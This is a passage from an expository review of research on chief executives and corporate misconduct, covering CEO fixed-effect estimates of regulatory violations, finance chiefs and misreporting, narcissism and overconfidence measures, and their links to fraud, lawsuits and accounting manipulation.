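Kutter studied that subject using federal violations he had gathered from Violation Tracker. His full sample has 2,305 listed companies outside banking and utilities, and 772 of them accounted for all 28,590 violations. In an average year, 22.6 percent of the companies in the sample had at least one recorded violation.

The estimates of the CEO effect come from a much smaller group of 626 chief executives at 272 companies. Of these, 149 were "movers" who had run more than one company, and the other 477 had run one of the companies the movers led. As in the study by Coles and Li, the movers' records at different companies let the model separate a company's effect from the effects of the people who led it.

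Kutter measured three outcomes: whether a company had any violation in a given year, how many it had, and how much it paid. He put the counts on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three violations to seven counts the same as a rise from one to three. This stops the few companies with very long records from dominating the results. The model includes a term for each company, each year and each chief executive, along with measures such as the company's size and debt.

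For the number of violations, the full model had an R-squared of 80.93 percent. Kutter then divided the explained variation between the different sets of terms. The share for chief executives depends on how closely their terms move with the violations:

CEO share of total variation = covariance(CEO terms, violations) / variance(violations)

On this measure, chief executives accounted for 55.79 percent of the explained variation, companies for 39.71 percent, and the year and company characteristics for the remaining 4.50 percent. Since the explained variation was about 81 percent of the total, chief executives accounted for about 45 percent of the total (0.5579 × 0.8093 = 0.45). The same calculation attributes to chief executives about 37 percent of the variation in whether a company had any violation and 41 percent of the variation in the amount it paid.

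### Why 45 percent is not a forecast

This figure measures how well the model fits the same years that Kutter used to build it. It doesn't mean that someone who knows the chief executive can predict almost half of a company's future violations. Suppose a chief executive's company commits 2, 3, 10, 4 and 6 violations over five years. Her term in the model reflects the average of all five years, including the third, which it then helps to "explain". A forecaster at the end of the second year would have known only about the 2 and the 3, and would have expected far fewer than 10. The model has no estimate for someone who has never run a company.

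To test prediction properly, a researcher would estimate the terms on earlier years and use them to forecast later years. The forecasts would also need to beat a simple rule, such as expecting each company to repeat last year's count. Kutter set out to test whether chief executives make a difference, and he reports no forecasts of this kind.

Chance could also account for some of the variation that Kutter's model explains. The gap between R-squared and adjusted R-squared implies that the model had about 800 terms for 3,137 yearly observations. That many terms would appear to explain about 26 percent of the variation in random numbers. Adjusting for the number of terms lowers the explained share only from 80.9 to 74.3 percent, so luck that changes every year cannot account for most of it.

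Luck that lasts for several years might be mistaken for a chief executive's influence. An agency that finds one problem may return to look for others, and the Environmental Protection Agency considers a company's past compliance when it sets penalties. Recorded violations can therefore come in runs. In a statistical model with a separate term for each chief executive, a run that happens to coincide with a tenure will look like that executive's effect. Jarosiewicz and Ross found that managers' invented careers produced effects on company policies, such as debt and research spending, about as strong as those of their real careers. They did not study misconduct, but Kutter's data could easily have the same weakness. Neither Kutter nor Wernicke and colleagues report a placebo test, which would keep each company's violations as they are and assign the chief executives' tenures at random.

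Some of Kutter's other regressions include terms for companies and years but not for chief executives, so they offer a rough check on how much the chief executives add. For the number of violations, their adjusted R-squared was 73.0 percent in the full sample and 67.0 percent among the 772 companies with a record, compared with 74.3 percent for the model with CEO terms. The samples differ, so the gaps of one and seven points are not proper estimates of the CEO effect. Still, a model that identifies the company but not its chief executive seems to explain most of the variation that the model with CEO terms explains. Much of the 45 percent attributed to chief executives probably reflects lasting differences between companies. The model relies on 149 movers to separate the two, and if those movers happened to have unusual years, it will have separated them wrongly for everyone connected to the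 movers.

### Pay, boards and delayed penalties

Differences between chief executives' terms can also reflect other things that stay the same while one person is in office, such as pay. Bouwmeester and Matthaei's *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance* compares executives' pay with Violation Tracker fines over the past 25 years, using only companies with at least one fine. Companies that paid more in shares and options had more violations, while those with higher fixed pay relative to their size had fewer. One explanation is that skipping compliance saves money now and raises the share price, while any fine comes later.

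This 2026 study suggests that Kutter's estimates of the CEO effect may reflect how chief executives are paid, though it does not estimate a CEO effect itself. If a board pays one chief executive mostly in shares and the next mostly in salary, a change in violations caused by pay will look like a difference between the two people. Kutter's estimates do not account for pay, but his later tests of ability do.

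Boards may also differ from one chief executive to the next. Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, studied 2,844 listed American companies and found more violations where the chief executive also chaired the board. This could mean that weak oversight allows more rule-breaking, or that a certain kind of person tends to get both jobs. The CEO effect would include either influence.

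It can also be unclear who was in charge when the offence took place. Eugster and colleagues point out that Violation Tracker data show when a penalty was imposed but not when the misconduct occurred. They expect the delay to be short, but a case about toxic waste can take years to settle. Kutter matches each year's penalties with the previous year's chief executive, which helps with short delays. With longer delays, the model will attribute a predecessor's misconduct to a successor.

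### Financial offences are different

The results vary widely by type of offence. The first two columns of the table below describe all 28,590 violations. The last two show how well Kutter's full model, which has terms for companies, years and chief executives, fits the number of violations of each type.

| Type of offence | Share of violations | Share of penalties | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
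| Workplace safety | 68.8% | 5.2% | 77.2% | 69.3% |
| Environmental | 16.7% | 21.7% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| Fair employment | 11.1% | 12.9% | 47.6% | 29.4% |
| Financial | 1.9% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 8.7% |

The 45 percent mostly reflects workplace safety violations, which dominate the overall count. Railway safety violations alone make up more than a quarter of the total. Financial offences are rare but expensive, and the model explains very little about when they occur. Its R-squared for them is 32.2 percent, not far above the 26 percent expected from random numbers. The CEO terms were statistically significant for financial offences as a group, which includes tax evasion and false claims against the government. But Kutter found no significant CEO effect when he looked only at accounting fraud and other securities cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Department of Justice.

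The weak result for fraud may be partly due to thin data, so it does not show that chief executives have little to do with fraud. A model that compares years within companies needs repeated events, and most companies never face a fraud case, let alone one under each of several leaders. Agencies also pursue some offences much more intensively than others. According to research that Kutter cites, the workplace safety regulator conducts more than 80,000 investigations a year, while the Securities and Exchange Commission completes about 1,000. Frequent inspections produce a long and fairly steady record for the model to fit, and the strong result for safety may be partly due to violations that come in runs.

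Kutter also checked whether the same chief executives had high estimates for several types of offence. Those associated with more safety violations tended to have more environmental and employment violations too, although the rank correlations were modest, at about 0.2. The link between safety and financial offences was inconsistent. For the chance of having any violation, the correlation was −0.28 by rank but +0.25 when he used the size of the estimates.

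Kutter prefers the rankings because a few extreme estimates can distort the other measure. But the result changes sign between the two measures, so it is weak evidence that chief executives with poor safety records keep cleaner accounts. It is still a reason not to use one kind of offence to predict the other. On these data, an investor worried about fraud would learn little from a string of safety fines.

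### Abler chief executives and more violations

The terms for individual chief executives do not show what kind of leader has more violations. Kutter therefore tested one characteristic, ability, and considered two opposing predictions. Able chief executives have a reputation to protect, which should make them more careful. But they may also have more profitable uses for money that would otherwise be spent on compliance, and may be better at avoiding detection or keeping penalties down.

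Kutter's main measure of managerial ability comes from earlier research. It starts by comparing how much revenue companies in the same industry get from their spending and assets. A company's score is the efficiency that remains after removing the part associated with factors such as size and market share. Kutter then tests whether a company has more violations after years in which its score is higher than usual.

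An increase of one standard deviation in ability went with a small rise in the chance of a violation, from 22.6 to 23.6 percent. The number of violations rose by 1.2 percent and the penalties by 5 percent. Among companies with at least one violation in the period, the number rose by 2.1 percent and the penalties by 9.4 percent. The pattern held for safety, employment and environmental offences taken together, but Kutter found no relationship between ability and financial offences.

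He suggests two reasons for this difference. First, federal law caps many fines for safety and employment offences, so a company can estimate what breaking the rules will cost, while penalties for financial offences are less predictable and can run to billions of dollars. Second, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts, but no similar law requires them to certify that its workplaces are safe.

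The ability measure may partly record the corner-cutting it is supposed to predict, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. A company that spends less on safety and sells just as much will look more efficient, and its chief executive will look abler. Kutter obtained similar but weaker results with a second measure, based on whether a company's shares did better than those of its competitors. This makes it less likely that errors in the first measure explain the result, but investors also reward lower costs, so the second measure may have the same problem. The relationship with non-financial offences also remained when he kept only the years after departures that the board had probably not forced, although it was only marginally significant for the number of violations.

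Whatever the explanation, a rise of one percentage point is of little use for picking out offenders. A regulator that inspected companies with abler chief executives first would find violations at almost the same rate as one that chose companies at random.

### Finance chiefs and misreporting

One reason for the weak CEO effect on financial offences may be that finance chiefs matter more. They choose how to account for transactions, run the internal controls and prepare the reports. In a companion study, Kutter and Katharina Weiß compared finance chiefs with chief executives, using restatements of accounts and enforcement releases from 1995 to 2016. They mainly followed people who moved between companies, as Bertrand and Schoar did.

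Kutter and Weiß found that adding terms for individual chief executives raised the share of variation in misreporting that their model explained by 3.77 percentage points, while adding terms for finance chiefs raised it by 12.17 points. The gap is smaller when measured by adjusted R-squared, which rose by 3.62 points for chief executives and 9.37 for finance chiefs. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the estimated individual effects was associated with a rise in the chance of misreporting of 14 percentage points for chief executives and 23 points for finance chiefs.

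They then looked only at irregularities, the more serious restatements in which the misstatement was probably intentional. For these, finance chiefs added 11.03 points and chief executives 7.90. The effect of chief executives was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for who the finance chief was, but the effect of finance chiefs remained significant even after accounting for the chief executive.

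Kutter and Weiß discuss earlier research suggesting that finance chiefs take part in manipulation mostly because chief executives pressure them. They reply that their estimates depend on patterns that follow a finance chief from one company to another, which pressure from a single chief executive could not produce. This argument is sensible only if the patterns are real, and the study uses the same method that produced strong effects when applied to invented careers. Restatements are particularly prone to this problem because one correction often covers several years in a row. A single error can then span most of a finance chief's time at a company and look like a personal habit.

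The comparison between the two jobs is somewhat more reliable than either estimate alone, because the same objection applies to both estimates. It is still imperfect, because the finance chiefs and chief executives who changed companies did not work at the same set of firms. But if finance chiefs matter even as much as chief executives, a study that measures only the chief executive's personality leaves out one of the people most likely to know that the accounts are false.

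## Narcissistic chief executives, fraud and lawsuits

To identify what kind of person a board should avoid, researchers have to measure specific traits, because even a reliable estimate of how much chief executives differ isn't enough. Narcissism is one of the traits they study most. Researchers use the term to mean a personality trait that varies by degree (grandiosity, entitlement, a need for admiration), not a clinical diagnosis.

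Psychological research gives plausible reasons to expect narcissists to break more rules. *See You in Court* (O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman, 2018) cites studies in which they respond strongly to rewards, weakly to the threat of punishment and poorly to advice. A chief executive like that might think a flattering profit figure worth the risk of an investigation. Several studies find more fraud, lawsuits or adjusted accounts under leaders who score high on narcissism. But most infer narcissism from public information such as photographs and pay, which also depend on how powerful, successful and famous a chief executive is.

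### Scoring people who will not sit a test

Psychologists usually measure narcissism with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire in which people choose the statement in each pair that describes them better. For example, they choose whether they insist on getting the respect they are due or usually get the respect they deserve. Few chief executives of large companies will fill in the questionnaire.

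In 2007 the management scholars Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick used public documents to build an index of narcissism for 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies. Chief executives scored four points if the annual report pictured them alone on more than half a page, three if they were alone in a smaller picture, two if they were pictured with other executives, and one if they were not pictured. The index also measured how often press releases named them, how often they said "I" in interviews, and how far their cash and non-cash pay each exceeded that of the next best-paid executive. Companies whose chief executives scored high made bolder moves, such as acquisitions, and had more erratic results.

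Most later studies dropped the pronouns, and some researchers looked for other traces. Each measure could easily be picking up something besides narcissism:

| Measure | What researchers record | What else it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Its size in the annual report, and who else is in it | The designers' taste, or a good year |
| Press releases | How often they name the chief executive | Company policy on publicity |
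| Relative pay | Pay divided by that of the next executive | Bargaining power, or a real gap in ability |
| Pronouns | "I" compared with "we" in interviews or calls with analysts | Speaking style, or the questions asked |
| Signature | Its area, divided by the number of letters | Habit, self-esteem or dominance |
| Video ratings | Psychologists' judgement of recorded interviews | Media training |
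| Employee survey | Ratings on words such as "arrogant" and "boastful" | Whether staff like their boss |

The argument for using signature size to measure narcissism is that nobody else in the company controls an executive's signature. Ham, Lang and colleagues (2017), in *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality*, point out that committees set pay and that consultants influence press releases and annual reports. They tested the signature measure in a laboratory. Each participant received some money and reported the amount to a partner, and the two then shared it based on that report. Participants who had signed the consent form in a larger hand scored higher on the narcissism questionnaire and misreported by more. The test used only 63 students, so it is weak evidence for judging thousands of executives.

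Employee surveys are closer to an ordinary personality test. O'Reilly and colleagues asked 250 employees of 32 technology companies, about eight at each, to rate their chief executive on eight adjectives meant to measure narcissism. Employees of the same company mostly agreed. However, the narcissism ratings had a correlation of −0.83 with ratings of the chief executive's agreeableness, so the survey may have measured little more than how unpleasant staff found their chief executive.

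### How well the measures agree

If these methods all measured the same trait, they would rank chief executives in much the same order. A correlation of 1 between two methods would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Comparison | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 index and psychologists' ratings of videos | 24 | 0.84 |
| 2007 index and stock analysts' ratings | 39 | 0.82 |
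| Employee survey and signature size | 24 | 0.55 |
| 2007 index and a later score with 15 indicators | 436 | 0.53 |
| Employee survey and pronouns in shareholder letters | 25 | 0.27 |
| Simulated index and questionnaire, general public | 601 | 0.26 |
| Simulated index and questionnaire, German managers | 97 | 0.15 |

The highest figures come from small groups, and another comparison with video ratings gave only 0.40. Analysts also know a chief executive's reputation and have probably seen the photographs and the pay figures, so they may agree with the index because both reflect the same public image.

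The two lowest figures come from an exercise in which people played the chief executive of a large company. They chose their own photograph, pay and press releases, and also filled in the questionnaire. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about one in five people in the top tenth on the index were also in the top tenth on the questionnaire, compared with one in ten by chance. The exercise may understate how well the index works for people running real companies, but it is the most direct comparison of the index with an established test of narcissism.

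The exercise also varied how well the imaginary company had done. Members of the public scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the index after a good year than after a bad one, while the German managers scored higher after a bad year. It is unclear why the two groups differed, but a measure of a stable trait should not change with last year's profits.

The indicators in the index are often inconsistent with one another too. Of 43 studies that used public traces of this kind, only six reported acceptable agreement between their indicators, and those six covered about 5 percent of the chief executives studied.

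Poor measurement can hide a real effect. Suppose narcissism has a true correlation of 0.30 with some kind of misconduct, and the index has a correlation of 0.26 with narcissism. If the rest of the index were random noise, its correlation with misconduct would be only 0.26 × 0.30, or about 0.08. A study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that narcissism is harmless. But the index actually also includes power, publicity and pay, which may have their own links to misconduct and could produce a positive result even if narcissism were unrelated to it.

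### Fraud and flattering accounts

This problem is serious for the best-known study of fraud, *Narcissus Enters the Courtroom* (Rijsenbilt and Commandeur, 2013). The study scored the narcissism of chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1992 and 2008. It included only those with more than three years in the job, and compared their scores with enforcement releases. Executives with higher scores were more likely to be linked to fraud.

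The score combines 15 indicators from *CEO Narcissism*, Rijsenbilt's (2011) dissertation on 953 chief executives. They include news coverage, awards, personal use of the company jet, several measures of pay, whether the chief executive also chairs the board, how weak shareholders' rights are, and the number and value of acquisitions. Many of these could predict an enforcement release for reasons unrelated to personality. Eugster and colleagues found more violations where the chief executive also chaired the board. Acquisitions make accounts more complicated, and news coverage may bring a company to the regulator's attention. A study that combines all of these in one score cannot show that narcissism explains the link with enforcement releases.

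The evidence that the score measures narcissism is also limited. Rijsenbilt reports top scores for chief executives whom leading psychologists had identified as narcissists, but that check covered only five people. In *The Deliberate Engagement of Narcissistic CEOs in Earnings Management*, Buchholz, Lopatta and Maas (2019) compared the score with the 2007 index and found a correlation of 0.53. Some of that agreement is automatic because both scores use the photograph and relative pay.

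Buchholz and colleagues used almost the same 15 indicators to study accounting choices by 1,126 chief executives between 1992 and 2012. Profit and cash flow differ in any given year because a company may record a sale before the customer pays. Accountants call these differences accruals, and managers have some freedom over them, such as when they estimate how many customers will never pay. The researchers predicted each company's normal accruals from factors such as its sales growth and equipment, and attributed the rest to managers' discretion.

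They found no relationship between narcissism and the size of these discretionary accruals across the whole scale, but the highest-scoring tenth of the sample had discretionary accruals that were larger by 5.6 percent of company assets. Some of these adjustments raised profits and others lowered them. Lowering profits can also help a chief executive, because it creates a reserve for making a later year look better.

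A few extreme cases probably account for much of this gap. Before any statistical adjustment, discretionary accruals averaged 21 percent of assets in the top tenth and 15 percent elsewhere, but the medians were only 6 and 4 percent. Acquisitions can also distort this way of estimating accruals, and the top tenth reported them in 35 percent of years, compared with 21 percent for the rest. The link remained when the researchers used a second method that avoids this distortion. But when they compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth alone, the link remained statistically significant only for profit-raising adjustments.

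Another of their checks raises a doubt about the score. They added a fixed effect for each chief executive, and the link with the top tenth remained. But a fixed effect removes the influence of any stable personality trait, so the remaining link can come only from people who moved into or out of the top tenth while in office, perhaps after a pay rise or an acquisition. It cannot be evidence about a lasting difference between narcissists and others.

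Narcissism also seems to go with flattering figures outside the official accounts. The American Accounting Association describes research on 923 chief executives whose companies published an extra profit figure that left out supposedly one-off costs. Narcissistic chief executives left out larger costs, and those costs were more likely to recur, which suggests they were not one-off. This is misleading but well short of fraud. The same is true of most discretionary accruals, since managing earnings within the accounting rules is not necessarily illegal.

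The study of finance chiefs by Ham and colleagues has a better design. They measured signatures on notarised filings, where every signatory has a similar space to fill. Companies whose finance chiefs had larger signatures had more earnings management, slower recognition of losses, weaker internal controls and more restatements. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared the same company under different finance chiefs, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain it. It also held after they controlled for the chief executive's narcissism and for the finance chief's overconfidence, a separate trait. This fits Kutter and Weiß's finding that finance chiefs matter more than chief executives for misreporting.

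The result for finance chiefs is more convincing than the one for fraud, because signature size does not rise automatically with press coverage or the number of acquisitions. A company might still hire a bolder finance chief because it already wanted more aggressive accounting. A companion study of chief executives, described in WashU's *Signed, sealed … delivered?*, linked larger signatures to excessive investment in risky projects and to higher pay despite worse financial performance.

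### Lawsuits and the willingness to gamble

O'Reilly and colleagues compared employees' ratings of their chief executives' narcissism with the number of lawsuits that each of the 32 technology companies disclosed in its annual report for 2011. After controlling for company size, line of business and the chief executive's time in the job, they found that a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with about 65 percent more lawsuits. The lawsuits also lasted longer, by five months according to the article's table and seven according to its text.

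The estimate is very uncertain because the sample has so few companies. The article's confidence interval runs from about 19 percent more lawsuits to 114 percent more. A lawsuit also doesn't always mean a company broke the rules, since companies have to disclose any important case against them, including those they go on to win. Causation could also run the other way. Employees gave their ratings in 2010, when some of the cases were probably already under way, and staff at a company that was fighting in court may have come to see their chief executive as more combative.

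The researchers then ran two experiments, with 104 and 100 American participants recruited online. In the first, participants decided whether to launch a product after hearing that the chance of being sued was either 20 or 80 percent. In the second, they decided whether to settle a lawsuit that the company had a 20 or 80 percent chance of losing. Narcissism made no significant difference at the lower risk. At the higher risk, the more narcissistic participants were more likely to launch and less likely to settle. They also rated experts as less credible, although these correlations were modest, at about −0.25.

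O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that narcissists are more likely to ignore advice about the chance of failure. The payments they offered suggest a more charitable reading. Participants who chose the safe option received an extra $1. Those who took the risk received $5 if it paid off and $0.20 if it did not. At an 80 percent risk of failure, the average payment for gambling was therefore:

0.2 × $5.00 + 0.8 × $0.20 = $1.16

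That is slightly more than the safe dollar, assuming the researchers paid out at the stated odds, so someone who fully understood the advice could reasonably have gambled. The experiments are good evidence that narcissistic people tolerate more risk, but they do not show that they misjudge it. A real chief executive who loses a lawsuit also spends shareholders' money, which may make gambling even more attractive.

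Insider trading is another test of whether narcissists take legal risks. In a 2025 study covering 2,139 firm-years between 2012 and 2019, Jiang, John, Kim and Zhang scored chief executives by how often they said "I" instead of "we" when answering questions on earnings calls. The Smith School of Business' summary, *When Narcissism is a CEO's Kryptonite*, reports that more narcissistic chief executives made more "opportunistic" trades, amounting to an extra 5.4 percentage points of their companies' stock. The link was stronger at larger companies and weaker among chief executives with a legal background, and it appeared only among men.

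The researchers classed trades as routine if the chief executive had made the same kind of trade in the same month for three years running, and as opportunistic otherwise, so an "opportunistic" trade may be legal. The narcissists' trades were also less profitable than other people's, which would be surprising if they were exploiting secret information effectively. The researchers think inflated egos led these executives to underestimate the legal risk and overestimate their profits. Another possible explanation is that narcissists trade more often, on worse information. Both explanations rely on pronouns as a measure of narcissism, which is a weak measure, since O'Reilly and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between employees' ratings and pronouns in earnings calls.

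### What the reviews find

Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2019) reviewed the literature in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great* and identified five ways of measuring a chief executive's narcissism. They found some common themes across studies, but described the results as mixed and said they may depend on the method used.

A larger meta-analysis by Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová, covering 124 studies from 2007 to 2025, has since strengthened that suspicion. Narcissism often had a weak or even negative relationship with company performance when chief executives described themselves in questionnaires, but a slightly positive one when other people rated them. Measures based on public traces, including signatures, gave inconsistent results and may reflect something other than narcissism. Honsová says researchers still lack a measure that is both reliable and easy to obtain (*Is a Narcissistic Boss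 an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, Prague University of Economics and Business).

Researchers also disagree about whether narcissism is bad for companies. An earlier meta-analysis of 68 studies, Kraft's *The double-edged sword of CEO narcissism* (2022), concluded that narcissism can improve performance by encouraging innovation. These reviews mostly concern profits, so they do not settle the question about rule-breaking. But the studies of fraud and accounting rely on the same public traces of narcissism, so the same doubts apply to them.

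*CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which combined 420 studies, is the review closest to the subject of misconduct. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives scored higher on both social responsibility and irresponsibility. A narcissistic chief executive could cause both by funding good works that win admiration while taking risks that harm other people. Publicity could also explain both results, because outsiders can list more good deeds and more scandals at a company that is constantly in the news, and its chief executive will score higher on any narcissism index that counts press coverage. Ozgen and colleagues found that responsibility and irresponsibility tend to rise together across companies in general, which fits the publicity explanation at least as well as the other. Under either explanation, investors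 could not treat a good social rating as a sign that a company with a narcissistic chief executive obeys the law.

### Cause, selection or scrutiny

A link between narcissism in chief executives and recorded violations could arise because narcissists cause violations, because companies that already take risks hire narcissists, or because investigators look harder at companies with conspicuous leaders.

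Narcissists seem to have an advantage in becoming chief executives. *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), a meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but no more effective once they had. Extraversion could explain the first result, since selectors may be choosing outgoing people, some of whom are narcissists. This advantage in selection would link narcissism to violations only if boards that wanted risk were especially drawn to narcissistic candidates.

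O'Reilly and colleagues accept that companies with many lawsuits might prefer narcissistic chief executives, but think it unlikely. In their sample, newer chief executives were no more narcissistic than longer-serving ones and did not have more lawsuits. With only 32 companies, though, they could easily have missed a real tendency.

Chief executives can also influence their boards. Buchholz and colleagues cite research in which narcissistic chief executives favoured directors with similar personalities, and PsyPost's *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk taking* describes an attempt to detect their influence by analysing the tone of board discussions. If such leaders reshape their boards, a study that treats the board's appetite for risk as a separate cause will understate their effect. Rijsenbilt found weaker boards under chief executives who scored high for narcissism,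 but this result is partly built into the measure, because a chief executive who also chairs the board receives a higher score.

The effect of scrutiny is even harder to work out. Fame raises the 15-indicator score and may also make fraud easier to detect. Charm could make fraud harder to detect. Ham, Piorkowski and colleagues (2023) argue in *CFO Narcissism and the Power of Persuasion Over Analysts* that narcissistic finance chiefs are good at giving analysts a favourable view of the company, and satisfied analysts may ask fewer hard questions. Enforcement releases alone cannot show which effect is larger. Accounting adjustments are less affected by this problem because researchers calculate them from every company's accounts without waiting for a regulator to act.

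The experiments avoid the problems of hiring and detection, but they do not prove that narcissism causes lawsuits. The researchers assigned the level of risk at random but could not assign personality, so a related trait, such as a general taste for gambling, may explain the choices. Playing a chief executive for a few dollars is also very different from running a company with lawyers and a board.

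The evidence makes it fairly likely that narcissistic executives accept more legal risk and present more flattering figures. The evidence linking them to fraud is much weaker, because the main study uses a score that mixes personality with power and fame. A better test would measure narcissism before a person became chief executive, perhaps from signatures on old documents, so that holding the job could not have raised the score. Researchers would then study successions that followed a death or an illness, as Fee and colleagues did for financial policies.

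## Overconfident chief executives and the slide into misreporting

An executive may end up publishing false accounts without having planned to deceive anyone. If she expects an excellent year ahead, she may count a doubtful sale early and then be hiding a much larger gap a year later. Researchers therefore study overconfidence (overestimating one's own ability or a project's payoff) separately from narcissism, which also involves a need for admiration.

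Companies whose leaders score as overconfident face somewhat more accounting enforcement and more shareholder lawsuits. Other offences don't follow this pattern. Two studies of workplace safety reach opposite results, and overconfident chief executives seem to have fewer labour disputes. The usual measure of overconfidence, which is based on share options, may also partly reflect how well a company's shares have done.

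### Reading confidence from share options

An option gives an executive the right to buy her company's shares at a fixed "strike" price. Suppose the strike price is $30 and the shares now sell for $50. She could buy a share at $30, sell it at $50 and keep $20. That gain is 67 percent of the strike price, so the option is 67 percent "in the money".

A chief executive's salary, reputation and probably most of her savings already depend on her company. A cautious executive would therefore exercise a profitable stock option as soon as the rules allowed, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate argued in 2005 that an executive who keeps such an option must be unusually optimistic about the company. Their Longholder measure identifies executives who still hold options at least 40 percent in the money in the year the options expire. A related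 measure, Holder67, uses a 67 percent threshold and does not require the options to be in their final year.

Most chief executives' individual option contracts are hard to obtain, so later researchers estimate Holder67 from public totals:

confidence = average gain per option / average strike price

An executive counts as overconfident if this ratio reaches 0.67 in at least two years, and keeps the label from the first of those years onward. About half the chief executives qualify in the large American sample that Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2014), in *Why do executives commit ‘fraud on the market’?*, used to study lawsuits.

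Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list the main other reasons an executive might keep an option. She may know good news that the market does not, or want to delay paying tax. She may have hedged her holdings, or mind risk less than most people. Her board may forbid her to exercise the option. She may also be bad at judging when to exercise it, in which case the measure reflects low ability.

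The private-information explanation looks weak. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, point out that the executives in Malmendier and Tate's data who held on to these options earned poor returns, which one would not expect of people with inside knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues tested some of the other explanations with records from ghSMART, a firm that assesses candidates for senior jobs in four-hour interviews. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 became chief executives of listed companies, and nine of those were Longholders. These nine scored lower on analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. Psychologists associate these weaknesses with overconfidence, but the Longholders also scored lower on general ability, and Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the measure captures both overconfidence and lower ability. The sample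 of nine is very small, and the results were weaker for Holder67, the version that studies of misconduct tend to use.

Another problem is that options move into the money when the share price rises, so two equally optimistic executives will get different labels if one company's shares double and the other's stay flat. Rayfield and Unsal's *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?* reports that, in its sample of American companies, those with overconfident chief executives were younger, were more profitable and had higher market values relative to their assets. Any of these differences could affect how often a company gets into trouble.

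### How a small overstatement grows

In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), Schrand and Zechman give the best-known explanation of how optimism leads to false accounts. They read every enforcement release on 49 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of misstating their accounts.

They classed 13 of the 49 as frauds. In these cases, the regulator named personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive hand back profits or pay. Such evidence could meet the legal standard for intent to deceive. In most of the other 36, executives were trying to hit a budget or a market forecast, or to support the share price before raising money. At least one executive went to prison in over 45 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent of the other cases.

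Schrand and Zechman stress that the misstatements in the releases for the 36 cases were intentional. But they argue that the misreporting may have begun with an honest judgement that turned out too optimistic, or with a small deliberate overstatement by someone who expected to make up the difference soon.

An invented company shows how this can escalate. Investors expect a profit of $100 million this year, rising by 10 percent a year, but the company earns $95 million every year. In the first year, the chief executive covers the $5 million shortfall by counting some sales that belong to the next year.

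| Year | Profit investors expect | Profit actually earned | Already counted the year before | Borrowed from the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $95m | $0m | $5m |
| 2 | $110m | $95m | $5m | $20m |
| 3 | $121m | $95m | $20m | $46m |

The amount she has to borrow each year is

expected profit − actual profit + last year's borrowing

In the second year, the company again earns $95 million, but it has already reported $5 million of that. This leaves $90 million to report when investors expect $110 million, a gap of $20 million. The first $5 million might have come from a generous guess about when a customer would sign, but nobody closes a $20 million gap that way by accident. The chief executive now has to choose between admitting the problem and hiding it. Even if investors had expected no growth, the gap would have increased from $5 million to $10 million and then $15 million.

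If the company had earned $115 million in the second year, as she perhaps expected, it would have repaid the $5 million and still met its target, and probably no one would have noticed. An overconfident executive can end up in trouble even if she is as honest as her peers, because she overestimates the next year's earnings more often than they do.

The real cases fit this account reasonably well. Among the 36 companies, the median misstatement grew by 18 percent from the first year to the second and by another 26 percent in the third, although few cases lasted that long. Schrand and Zechman also compared each company with another of similar size in the same industry. With the misstatements removed, profits in the first year fell by a median of 38 percent at the accused companies and a similar 31 percent at the others. Unusually bad luck therefore does not seem to explain why one group overstated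 its profits and the other did not.

In the 13 frauds, by contrast, true profits collapsed in the first year. The false reporting continued even after business improved, and the misstated amounts did not steadily grow. An executive who only wanted to get through a bad period would presumably have stopped then.

It is harder to show that the 36 cases began with sincere optimism, because nobody recorded what the executives believed. A dishonest manager facing a bad year could produce the same pattern in the accounts. The best evidence of sincerity is that the accused companies kept hiring. Their workforces grew by a median of 28 percent in the year before the misstatement and 8 percent in its first year, compared with 11 and 6 percent at the matched companies. An executive who privately expects failure has little reason to hire. However, the accused companies also tended to be younger, and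 young companies often hire quickly.

The sample also contains only companies that the regulator caught. It leaves out executives whose optimism proved right, and an overstatement that keeps growing is probably easier to detect than one that stays small. The 49 cases make a slide from optimism into misreporting believable, but they cannot show how often optimistic accounting leads to misreporting.

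### Whether the accused were more overconfident

Schrand and Zechman then tested whether the people involved were more overconfident than their peers. They matched 70 accused executives from the 36 companies with people in similar posts at the comparison companies. The accused had lower salaries and bonuses. In some economic models, lower pay is a sign of overconfidence, because a moderately overconfident manager expects to succeed and so needs a smaller bonus to motivate her.

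This is weak evidence, because the same models predict that extremely overconfident managers will have larger bonuses. Executives in the fraud cases had higher pay, which Schrand and Zechman took as a sign of narcissism. Pay is a poor test if both low and high pay can indicate an inflated view of oneself. Education and gender, which psychologists have linked to overconfidence, generally did not differ between the accused and their peers. The accused had also spent less time at their companies, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Schrand and Zechman call the evidence from this sample mixed.

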